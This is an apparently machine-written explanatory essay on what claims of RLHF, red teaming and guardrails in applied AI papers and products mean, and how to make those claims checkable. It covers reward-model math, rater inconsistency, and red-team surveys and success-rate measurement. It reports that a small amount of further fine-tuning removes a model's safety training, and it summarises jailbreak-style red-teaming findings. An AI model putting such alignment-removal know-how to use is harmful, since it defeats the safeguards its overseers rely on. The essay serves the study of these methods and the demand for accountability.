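# How applied papers and products invoke RLHF, red teaming and guardrails without specifying them

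## What makes an alignment claim checkable

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the best-known ones. People in medicine, education, law and business then build their own tools on top: a tutor, a contract reader, an assistant that answers patients' questions after surgery. Alignment is the loose name for the work of getting such a model to behave as people want it to. Researchers who publish on these tools, and firms that sell them, often cover that work in a line like this one, which is invented but typical:

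> "The assistant is aligned with RLHF, was red-teamed, and has guardrails."

Call a study of this kind an applied paper: its authors use a language model for a task in some field and do not study alignment itself. The model underneath, usually a company's, is the base model. (Machine-learning researchers sometimes keep that term for a model fresh from text prediction, but the one behind a chatbot has normally had safety training as well.)

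In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns from their choices to score outputs, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. A guardrail is any measure meant to keep a system within bounds once people are using it. It can be a separate filtering program, a human reviewer, or just one line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a builder gives the model before the user types anything.

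### Naming, describing, giving evidence

The authors of the sample sentence name three techniques and stop there. They could also have described what they did, or given evidence that it worked. For the surgery assistant, with made-up details, the difference might look like this:

| Named | Described | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "aligned with RLHF" | Twelve nurses compared 4,000 pairs of answers and picked the one that was safer to send. We trained a reward model on their choices, then trained the assistant against it. | On 300 new questions, surgeons who did not know which version they were reading found 9 unsafe answers from the base model and 3 from ours. |
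| "was red-teamed" | Four nurses and two security researchers spent 40 hours trying to get the March version to recommend a dangerous dose. | They succeeded in 31 of 600 attempts. After we changed the system prompt, the same 600 attempts succeeded 4 times. |
| "has guardrails" | A separate classifier reads each message and passes any mention of chest pain to the nurse on duty. | The classifier caught 96 of 100 test messages about chest pain and wrongly stopped 11 of 400 others. |

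Nine unsafe answers against three is a small difference, and a sceptic might put it down to luck, but they can use the counts to examine the claim.

Describing how an assistant was trained is separate from giving evidence that it is safe. A team can run RLHF exactly as described and end up with an assistant no safer than before, perhaps because the raters were tired and kept picking the longer answer. Another team can report a very low rate of unsafe answers without explaining how it achieved that rate. The reader then learns something about that version of the assistant, but not whether RLHF contributed to the result.

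Spelda and Stritecky (2025) explain in *Security practices in AI development* why evidence for an alignment claim never amounts to a guarantee. Raters give incomplete or inconsistent feedback, the reward model may generalise wrongly from it, and nobody can try every request a user might make. The paper borrows an argument about ordinary software, that even a simple program has more possible paths than anyone could run, so any statement about its overall reliability is a prediction from a sample. This is also true of a language model, so a claim that an alignment method worked has to mean that it worked on the tests that were run, with the version tested.

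### What an outsider could find false

A checkable claim contains enough detail that an outsider with suitable access could find it false. This is close to the definition of a "verifiable claim" in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), which is a falsifiable statement on which evidence and arguments can bear. The paper's examples of AI developers' promises range from following a data protocol the developer has specified to acting broadly in line with society's interests. An inspector could catch a company breaking the first promise, but it is hard to say what would count as breaking the second.

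The sample sentence does badly on this test. "Has guardrails" is almost impossible to disprove, since a one-line instruction in the system prompt to be careful would make it true. "Was red-teamed" is nearly as hard to disprove, because an afternoon of informal testing would count, and Spelda and Stritecky point out that the term refers to no well-defined practice. "Aligned with RLHF" is a little better, because the model either was trained with RLHF or wasn't, though "aligned" adds nothing testable. By contrast, anyone with the classifier and the messages could check whether the figure of 96 messages in 100 is wrong.

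People can argue properly about a checkable claim, even if it turns out to be false or unimportant. Brundage and colleagues describe how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence separate a claim from the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. Suppose the claim is that the surgery assistant seldom gives unsafe advice. The evidence is the surgeons' count, and the argument is that the 300 test questions resemble what patients really ask. A doubter can dispute that argument while accepting every number in the table.

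Claims about human oversight need to be just as specific. In *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, an editorial in *JMIR Mental Health*, Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026) argue that "human-in-the-loop" is not enough as a safety claim on its own. They want to know who is responsible, what that person can see, when they act, and what authority they have to change a patient's care.

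The definition includes "suitable access" because some details have to stay private. A hospital cannot publish its patients' messages, and a company may have good reason not to disclose its red team's successful attacks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and propose that independent auditors examine them under secure conditions. A claim can therefore be checkable even if ordinary readers cannot check it. But while confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the attack prompts, it is a much weaker reason to withhold how many attempts the team made and which version it tested.

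### Whose alignment it was

A reader of the sample sentence cannot tell who did the work. The developer of a base model has usually already given it safety training, which may be called the supplier's alignment. Suppliers advertise this training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes OpenAI on using RLHF to make its models safer and more aligned, and Google on using it to improve its chatbot Bard. So an applied team that only sent its questions to OpenAI's model could truthfully write "the assistant is aligned with RLHF." A surgeon who read that would probably assume that someone had asked clinicians which answers were safe.

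The supplier had a more general aim. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, observe that the leading providers align their models to generic helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They argue that builders should also ask what knowledge and skills a model needs for its intended purpose, and who its audience is. A model can be polite, open about its limits and unwilling to help anyone make a weapon, and still fail to recognize that a swollen calf after surgery may be an emergency.

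Applied authors can undo a supplier's alignment work by training the model further. Spelda and Stritecky cite experiments in which fewer than 100 examples of further training were enough to break a model's alignment, and in which further training on harmless material also weakened it. A team that trains a model on its own clinic's transcripts therefore cannot assume that the supplier's claims still hold without testing them. Some protections are also outside the model, and Birk and colleagues warn that they often differ between the model itself, the finished product and the API, the interface developers use to access the model. Authors who write "we tested ChatGPT" do not distinguish between these.

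Large institutions also rely on suppliers' claims. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that the European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give access to its archives. By their account, the Parliament chose these models because Anthropic claimed that Constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow written principles, was value-aligned. They add that nobody had independently evaluated the approach.

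Separating the two kinds of work takes a few more sentences:

> "We reached the base model (version and date in the appendix) through its API. Its developer trained it with RLHF; we did no further training. We wrote the system prompt, and two of us spent a day trying to get unsafe dosing advice out of the assistant."

That is a modest amount of safety work, and the reader can now see that it is modest.

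### "Alignment" as an empty signifier

Authors can do all of this and still not say what they have aligned the assistant with. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue that "alignment" often works as an empty signifier. They take the term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for words with no fixed meaning that different groups can unite around, each supplying its own content. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values as long as nobody says which values. Kirk and colleagues list authors who have used "alignment" to mean agreement with people's standards, wants, motives, intentions or goals, and others who have used it to mean preventing suffering or far-future catastrophe. They also worry that leaving the word vague could let a small group take the power to define it and present their definition as everyone's.

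Anyone who collects data has to be specific, because they must write instructions for the raters and choose a question to ask them. Kirk and colleagues sort these decisions by whether the target behaviours are broad ("which answer is better?") or named ("which answer is more honest?"), and by whether the researchers prescribe what those words mean or leave it to the raters.

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, call it a tie, or call both bad. The target is broad, and visitors decide for themselves what "better" means. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model to write summaries, asked raters an equally broad question, which summary is best, but gave them a detailed account of what makes a summary good. The Google team behind LaMDA, an early chatbot model, named its targets, which included safety and informativeness, and wrote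 detailed definitions, drawing on Google's own AI principles to define safety. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic also named a target, harm, when they recruited people to red-team a model, but they deliberately left "harmful" undefined so that the red team could decide what it meant.

Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to know which of these four approaches they took and to report it, but they do not rank the approaches. A researcher studying how ideas of harm vary wants raters to disagree, while a company enforcing a policy wants them to agree. Some work does not fit neatly into one approach. Kirk and colleagues found one early paper that called the judging of summaries subjective and, on the same page, referred to "noise" in the labels.

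The two questions reveal a gap in the table above. It's clear that the nurses picked the answer that was "safer to send", but nobody has defined "safer". One nurse may favour the answer that gets the patient to hospital soonest, while another may favour the one that spares a frightened person a needless night in the emergency room. A reward model trained on both nurses' choices will learn some mixture of the two standards that nobody chose.

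Specialists also leave such words undefined. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, chosen partly by citation count, and judged that 79% neither defined nor described "values". That figure is rough because their annotators agreed on the item about 75% of the time, which is not far above chance when one answer is so common. They agreed more often on another finding, that 82% of the papers used people's preferences as a proxy for their values.

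### When the shorthand fails

Many specialists would not object to leaving these terms unspecified, since scientists often work well with loosely shared words. *Immunology and Population Health* (Fagan, 2023) describes immunologists who collaborate effectively with clinicians and population-health experts without any major consensus on theories, methods or concepts. "Aligned with RLHF" may work similarly. Two people who both train models will picture roughly the same procedure and know what to ask next, so spelling it out every time would waste their time.

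*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) considers a related defence, that the different meanings of alignment seldom conflict in practice. The paper accepts that some methods, such as filtering a model's training data, can serve several meanings at once, but it also finds conflicts. Some researchers call a system aligned when it reliably does what its developers and users want, others when it does not worsen social ills such as bias, and others when it does not pursue aims of its own that could end with AI taking control from people. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up pleases the first two groups, but researchers who fear a takeover may object because the change also makes the system more competent.

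Shorthand works only if readers can fill in what the writer left out, and readers from another field will fill in something different. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in older research on language processing, "alignment" meant matching elements across two sets, such as the words of a Chinese sentence and an English one. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025), which applies principal-agent theory from economics, treats false statements as a main alignment concern and social bias as another common one. A surgeon might reasonably take "aligned" to mean that the assistant follows her hospital's clinical guidelines. Fagan's immunologists can clear up such confusion because they work alongside the people they might misunderstand, but the surgeon has only the paper to go on when she decides whether to let patients use the assistant.

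The same confusion can lead a regulator to test for the wrong problem. Jha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent without distinguishing between the word's meanings. They warn that a regulator worried about demographic bias could end up testing whether a model can copy itself. They ask researchers to state what they are aligning, and to what. For the surgery assistant, that might mean aligning the replies patients see to the hospital's discharge guidelines. A doctor could start checking the replies against those guidelines the same day.

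## What "trained with human feedback" can mean

RLHF is a definite procedure, but every step involves choices. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists several early ones: who rates the outputs, what instructions the raters get, and how developers check the raters' work and combine conflicting judgments. Developers make more choices when they fit the reward model and use it in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Two teams that make different choices can both truthfully write "we used RLHF" about assistants that behave quite differently.

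### Collecting the comparisons

For the made-up surgery assistant, twelve nurses compared 4,000 pairs of answers. Whether nurses were the right people to ask depends on what the developers wanted from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for. They can supply evidence, either about a fact (is this dose correct?) or about what a community thinks (would most patients find this rude?). Or they can have authority, so that the developers treat their verdict as a reason to change the model even when the developers disagree with it, as when a government lets an independent agency decide a question.

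These roles call for different people. A hospital that wants raters to apply its own discharge policy should pick people who know the policy. If it wants to check whether doses are right, it should ask pharmacists and exclude anyone who can't tell. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority, but suggests that a group can have it if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the developers have agreed to let it decide. Twelve nurses from one ward are not such a sample, so they would lack this authority even if their judgment were good.

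The wording of the question matters too. A nurse asked "Which best fits company policy?" will try to work out what the company wants, whereas asking her whether the system should be able to produce such a reply at all is closer to giving her a vote on how the system behaves.

Developers usually check their raters, and the kind of check can show which role they had in mind for them. Some compare each rater's answers with a set that the developers labelled themselves. Coyne takes this as a clear sign of extension, because a team that drops the nurses who do badly against its own labels is using the rest to reproduce its own opinions, even if it calls them clinical experts in its paper. Other teams measure how often raters agree with one another. High agreement is reassuring when the question has a right answer, but when the raters are there to represent a public with mixed views, low agreement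 may only mean that they represent it well.

The developers then have to decide how to record disagreements. Suppose all twelve nurses judge one pair of answers, and nine prefer answer A. The developers can pass on all twelve votes or record a single win for A, and this choice changes what the reward model learns.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model gives every answer a score, written r. To get from comparisons to scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

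> P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts a 50–50 split among raters. With a gap of 1, it predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

For the nurses who split nine to three, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, if the developers kept all twelve votes and this pair is the only one. If they recorded only a single win for A, the data omit the three votes for B and show A winning every time. No gap is large enough to fit that perfectly, so training pushes the gap upwards, although it won't grow without limit because the reward model has thousands of other pairs to fit as well.

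With this formula, a reader who sees only the reward model also cannot tell a serious clinical dispute from indifference. If six nurses feel strongly that A is safer and six feel just as strongly that B is, the best-fitting gap is zero, as it would be if all twelve had tossed a coin.

### Optimising for the reward

In the last step, developers train the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

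> average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answers have moved from the old model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. A model that hasn't changed has a divergence of zero. The developers choose a number, β, that sets how heavily training penalizes the divergence.

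They apply that penalty because the reward model is reliable only on answers like the ones raters saw. If the nurses usually picked the more cautious reply, the reward model may give its highest scores to replies that send every patient to the emergency room. Without the penalty, the trained model will tend to give such replies.

The best possible trade-off has an exact form. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

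> starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The phrase "we used RLHF" doesn't specify β, which affects how strongly the model favours answers with higher rewards. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the odds in favour of the better answer at the optimum are exp(1/β) to 1. When β is 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so the model gives the better answer 73% of the time. When β is 0.1, they are about 22,000 to 1, and the model gives the better answer more than 99.99% of the time.

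The arithmetic below shows why the optimum moves so far. It sets the rewards at 0 and 1 and scores three possible models.

| Chance of the better answer | Average reward | Divergence | Total if β = 1 | Total if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (unchanged) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 99.995% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

With β at 1, near-certainty costs more than it earns. With β at 0.1 it is cheap.

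The Bradley–Terry formula also assigns a reward gap of 1 when 73% of raters prefer one answer to the other. So with β at 1, the model in this example gives the two answers in the same proportions as the raters chose them, and with β at 0.1 it almost always gives the majority's choice. Which setting is better depends on the question. A hospital would want the assistant to answer a question about a dose the same way almost every time, but might be happy with some variety in how it comforts people.

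The starting model also matters. If it gave the better answer only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise that to 2.7% with β at 1 and to 99.6% with β at 0.1. A team that repeats someone else's RLHF on another base model may therefore get a different assistant.

A value of β means little unless the paper also gives the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. In practice, training generally stops short of the optimum, so the resulting model also depends on the algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which changes the model in small, limited steps) and on when the developers stop.

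### Where the label stretches

A product may run on a model that its supplier trained with RLHF. For example, HopeBot is a chatbot that screens people for depression. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, describes it as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with prompts that fix the order and scoring of a standard questionnaire, and no reported fine-tuning. Any RLHF here was OpenAI's, and it did not make HopeBot safe for depression screening. When simulated users sent suicidal messages, HopeBot answered with generic reassurance and did not direct them to emergency care.

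Fine-tuning on expert dialogues also uses human work, but it is not RLHF. The developers of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, trained two openly available models on expert-curated transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy. A model trained this way learns to imitate the transcripts, so nobody has to compare its outputs and there is no reward model. Developers often do similar training before RLHF. Fine-tuning alone may be the better method for a therapy chatbot, but a reader who thinks it was RLHF will assume that someone read the chatbot's own replies and marked down the bad ones.

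Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a much closer case. Developers collect the same comparisons but, as Coyne notes, skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They can do this because the formula for the optimum also works backwards. From how far a model has moved, one can calculate the reward that would have justified the move:

> r(answer) = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant

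The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels out of r(A) − r(B). Developers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the language model itself until it fits the raters' choices. In the worked example, where β is 1, the move from 50% to 73% implies a reward gap of log(0.73/0.27), again about 1.

Strictly speaking, DPO is not RLHF. Calling it RLHF is a small error if the paper also names DPO, because with either method a reader needs to ask about the raters, their instructions, their disagreements and β.

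Reinforcement learning can use feedback from another AI instead of human raters, which researchers usually call reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to pick the less harmful of two answers, and a reward model learns from those picks. People contributed their judgment by writing the principles, but no person compared the answers for harm.

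The loosest use of the label is in the chatbot review. Olisaeloka and colleagues write that a few studies used "adaptive loops or reinforcement learning from human feedback", which let users confirm or correct the chatbot's guess about their emotional state. They cite two studies for this, but in their table of all 21 studies they apply the term to only one, *Harnessing AI in Anxiety Management* (Manole, Cârciumaru and colleagues, 2024).

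That study gave a chatbot built on ChatGPT to 50 people with mild to moderate anxiety for two seven-day periods about two months apart. The researchers steered ChatGPT with prompts. The chatbot asked people how they felt, looked for emotional cues and physical symptoms in their replies, and used rules to choose an exercise, such as slow breathing for intense distress or muscle relaxation for tension. Afterwards, people could report whether the exercise had helped. Manole and colleagues say the system logged responses like "This didn't work for me" to refine later interactions.

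The paper's text never mentions RLHF, a reward model or any further training of ChatGPT. The user feedback it describes was about the exercises, not the chatbot's guesses about users' moods. It doesn't explain how the logged responses changed later advice. Perhaps the earlier messages were still in ChatGPT's context, or a rule stopped it from offering a failed exercise twice. Neither would be RLHF, and on this evidence the term came from the reviewers.

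A team could use corrections of this kind for RLHF by collecting thousands of them, training a reward model to predict which guesses users accept, and training the chatbot against that reward model. But if the chatbot only uses a correction to register that this user is tired and not sad, the correction is ordinary input, and the chatbot will make the same mistake with the next person.

### What researchers report about their raters

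*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence of how often researchers supply the details that would settle such questions. It audited 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at leading venues for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The audit found 2,667 annotation tasks, each a job in which people labelled, wrote or judged material under one set of instructions.

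| Detail | Share of tasks for which authors reported it |
|---|---|
| How they recruited the raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Guidelines, released for others to read | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training given to raters | 18.7% |

These papers usually report where the raters came from and how much they did, but much less often what they were told to do. A paper might state, for example, that "twelve nurses compared 4,000 pairs" without giving the nurses' instructions.

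The audit covers human annotation in general, such as labelling the sentiment of tweets, so it is only indirect evidence about RLHF. Kunilovskaya and colleagues sorted tasks by whether people were building a dataset, setting a human benchmark or judging a model's outputs, with no separate category for preference data. Comparing answers for RLHF looks most like judging outputs. Authors reported less about those tasks than about building datasets, but this is at most a hint about how RLHF comparisons are reported. The papers also come from specialists, so the audit doesn't show how a team of surgeons would describe its raters.

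The percentages are also somewhat uncertain. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted them from the papers. On 41 papers that people had also coded by hand, it matched the agreed answer 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other (79.2%). Human coders agreed less on some items, including whether authors had released their guidelines. The auditors suspect that their figures make the field look better than it is, because the search picked out papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation. Some authors may have trained their raters without mentioning it.

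### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a reason to take seriously how a team trained its raters and what it did about unreliable ones. They argue that many of the responses used in RLHF are not stable preferences, since survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot.

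In two existing datasets, some raters contradicted themselves. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a request to an AI was, from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Contradictions this large are rare, but on pairs of PluriHarms requests that researchers judged equivalent, about one in six of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

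Ghafouri and colleagues then filtered out the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters. In the small groups of raters typical of RLHF, this flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The inconsistent raters were also more lenient, so their errors did not cancel out. Ratings from the less consistent half averaged about 13 points lower than those from the more consistent half.

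Part of that gap may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so a measure of consistency will favour severe raters whether or not they have thought harder. A team that keeps only the consistent raters might be selecting for severity. This doesn't weaken the main finding that the verdict on nearly one request in five depended on the choice of which raters to keep, which most readers would never think to ask about.

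The finding is about ratings of requests, but RLHF more often uses choices between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such choices can be easier, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model. A nurse who sees one reply with the right dose and one with ten times the dose will presumably make the same choice next week. She may choose differently if both replies are acceptable and she is asked which is "safer to send".

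Ghafouri and colleagues report that the contradictions persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness does not fully explain them. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation. If that holds more widely, a team cannot solve the problem by recruiting different raters, such as nurses, and has to show raters some pairs twice to check whether their choices are consistent.

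How a team should treat an inconsistent rater depends on why it recruited her. If the team wanted evidence about doses, it makes sense to drop or down-weight someone whose answers vary at random. If the raters' answers were meant to have authority because they came from a sample of the public, dropping her removes a vote, and the team owes its readers an explanation.

### The least a paper must state

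For a claim to have used RLHF to be checkable, a paper needs to give at least these details:

- the base model and its version, and whether the supplier or the authors did the RLHF;
- who compared the outputs, how many people and comparisons there were, and the exact question and instructions (or, if an AI did the comparing, which model and version, and its prompt);
- how many raters judged each pair, how the team settled disagreements, and which raters or comparisons it left out;
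- the algorithm, and β together with the scale of the rewards.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues ask for more details, including what the raters were paid and how well they knew the language. These are worth reporting, but an outsider can check whether a team did RLHF without knowing the raters' pay. A team that also claims RLHF made its assistant safer needs to test the assistant before and after the training.

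For the surgery assistant, the whole description fits in a paragraph:

> "We started from the supplier's chat model, which the supplier had already trained with RLHF. Twelve surgical nurses compared 4,000 pairs of replies and chose the reply in each pair that better followed our discharge guidelines. Three nurses judged each pair, and we kept the majority choice. We showed 200 pairs twice and dropped one nurse who changed her mind on more than a third of them. We fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model, scaled its scores to a standard deviation of 1, and trained with PPO at β = 0.1. The appendix gives the chat model's version and the nurses' instructions."

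An auditor with the nurses' files could put the dropped nurse back in and count how many of the majorities change.

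## What "red-teamed" can mean

Saying that an assistant was red-teamed reveals less about the method than saying it was trained with RLHF, which at least implies certain steps, such as comparing outputs. Red teaming implies only that someone looked for the assistant's weaknesses, whether for an afternoon or seven months, alone or with a crowd of strangers.

The name dates from the Cold War. In American military exercises of the 1960s, a red team modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team represented the United States. Computer-security specialists later adopted the idea, and their red teams try to break into an organisation's systems as an attacker would, but with the owner's permission. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker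 conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point.

AI researchers took the term "red teaming" from security without adopting all of the practices that went with it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call imitating an adversary the defining feature of red teaming. Before a security red team starts, it agrees rules of engagement with the organisation. These set out what the team may attack, which kind of attacker it will imitate, and who must be told about the findings. In a review that Sinha and colleagues cite, covering 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming, none of the AI papers reported this planning stage, though none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. A hospital's security officer who reads "was red-teamed" may therefore assume there was an agreed scope and a written report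 when neither existed.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the first broad survey of red teaming, found no agreed definition of the term. The survey covered 104 research papers and public accounts of six exercises. Companies ran five of these on their own models (OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude), and the sixth was the one at DEF CON.

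The six exercises had little in common. One was a search for risks to national security, but broad searches for "harmful" behaviour were more common. The attackers were hand-picked experts, crowdworkers, conference visitors or other language models. Crowdworkers and visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and could use the models only through an API. Experts had more freedom and sometimes got a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Two of the accounts mention six or seven months of red teaming before release.

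These choices affect what a red team finds. Some red teamers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A nurse with 40 minutes might collect a dozen rude replies from the surgery assistant and miss the dangerous dose that would take all day to find.

It also matters whether the team tested a model or a finished product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which tests both. According to the paper, an attack that works on a model may not work on the product built around it, and a team that tests only the model will miss weaknesses in the product's filters and databases. A supplier's red teaming of its base model is therefore little evidence of how a surgery assistant with its own system prompt and its own way of passing messages to nurses would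 respond to attack. The version tested matters too, because changing the system prompt can create or remove a weakness.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. In 69 of the 104 papers, researchers studied only harms whose definition is open to dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 covered only harms that Feffer and colleagues think nobody would accept, such as leaking private information. Fourteen covered both kinds, and two covered neither. When a harm is disputed, readers can't tell what counted as a successful attack unless the paper defines the harm.

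Organisers published examples of harmful output in only three of the six exercises, and in one of those they released all 38,961 attacks. All six turned up risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and it was often hard to tell whether anyone had properly dealt with the problems. Companies don't always fix flaws that another company has already patched. Sinha and colleagues describe a flaw that exposed training data. OpenAI patched it after researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

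Feffer and colleagues argue that using red teaming to answer every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them much. Their criticism covers government policy as well as company publicity. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times, but its definition didn't specify who should do the testing or what should happen to the results. The researchers fear that companies could treat red teaming as a stamp of approval, announcing that they did it without reporting what they found or fixed.

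They also concede that companies may do this work well behind closed doors, and that in all six cases red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The six cases may make red teaming look slightly more effective than it is, because they found the cases by searching for reports and news stories, and an exercise that found nothing is less likely to make the news. Still, a red team that finds a fault helps whoever can fix it, even if nobody publishes the findings. The charge of theatre applies when a company asks outsiders to feel reassured by an exercise but won't tell them what happened in it.

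### What counts as a success

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the harmful output sought. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that researchers use this name for several different calculations, many of which count the goals achieved, not the attempts that succeeded. Suppose each of 50 questions about painkillers has a 1% chance of drawing a dangerous dose from the surgery assistant. A team that asks each question once should expect a success rate of about 1%. If it asks each question 100 times and counts the question as a success when any of the answers is dangerous, it should expect 63%, even though the assistant is no more dangerous.

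Even exact counts can leave the unit unclear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reports harmful responses in 4 of 328 test cases. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the 4 is a count of prompts. A reader therefore can't work out how often a single response was harmful, which is what matters to a user.

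Many teams use another language model to judge which answers were harmful. If 2% of the assistant's answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of the safe ones, the reported rate of harmful answers will be about 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers will be false alarms. Comparisons between systems can also be misleading, because a judge may make different mistakes on each. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' worked examples, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

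The requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a study whose test requests were all supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

### What the instructions change

A follow-up to the 2024 survey examined one of these choices closely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, to see what the organisers had told the attackers. They found thirteen dimensions on which instructions vary:

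- how specific the area of risk is, how long the instructions are, and whether they include examples or define harm;
- what expertise attackers need, what they attack and through what access, and what conduct the rules allow;
- how the exercise divides up roles, judges success, and wants results written up;
- the limits on time or queries, whether attackers work at the same time, and what they get for taking part.

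Red-teaming instructions vary widely in specificity and length. One exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and listed its subtypes. Instructions range from one sentence to more than 500 words.

The team then ran a simulation to see how much the wording matters. They started with instructions that five organisations had written for human red teams: Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each one for three types of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. The same model then produced 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers ran them against five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave valid results. Another model scored each response out of ten, and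 a score of six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 0.217 with, 0.144 without |
| Definitions of harm | 0.151 with, 0.187 without |
| Length | 0.180 short, 0.149 medium, 0.192 long |
| Detail about the harm | 0.183 low, 0.161 medium, 0.173 high |

Attacks succeeded about one and a half times as often when the instructions included examples, but this result is observational. The researchers controlled which harm the instructions named and in how much detail, whereas the examples came with the original documents. Comparing instructions with and without examples therefore means comparing different organisations' documents, which also differ in many other ways. The sample of 20,812 doesn't solve this problem, because all the attacks derive from the same five documents. The result on definitions has the same weakness.

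The evidence is better for the choice of harm, which the researchers did control. They estimated that a typical change of risk domain (one standard deviation) changed the odds of eliciting harm by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. If attacks succeeded 17% of the time, those shifts would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%. So the kind of harm a team looks for may matter nearly as much as the model it tests. Both estimates are rough because the study had only three domains and five models.

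The main patterns held when the researchers used a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as a target. Nobody has yet shown that they hold for human attackers, and Feffer and colleagues do not present their simulation as a substitute for studies with people.

They conclude that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing what instructions the red team had. That's a little strong, since 31 dangerous doses are worth knowing about whatever the nurses were told. But it is true of low rates. If a red team gets almost nothing harmful out of the surgery assistant, the assistant may be robust, or the team may have been told to look in the wrong place.

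### No failures in 300 tries

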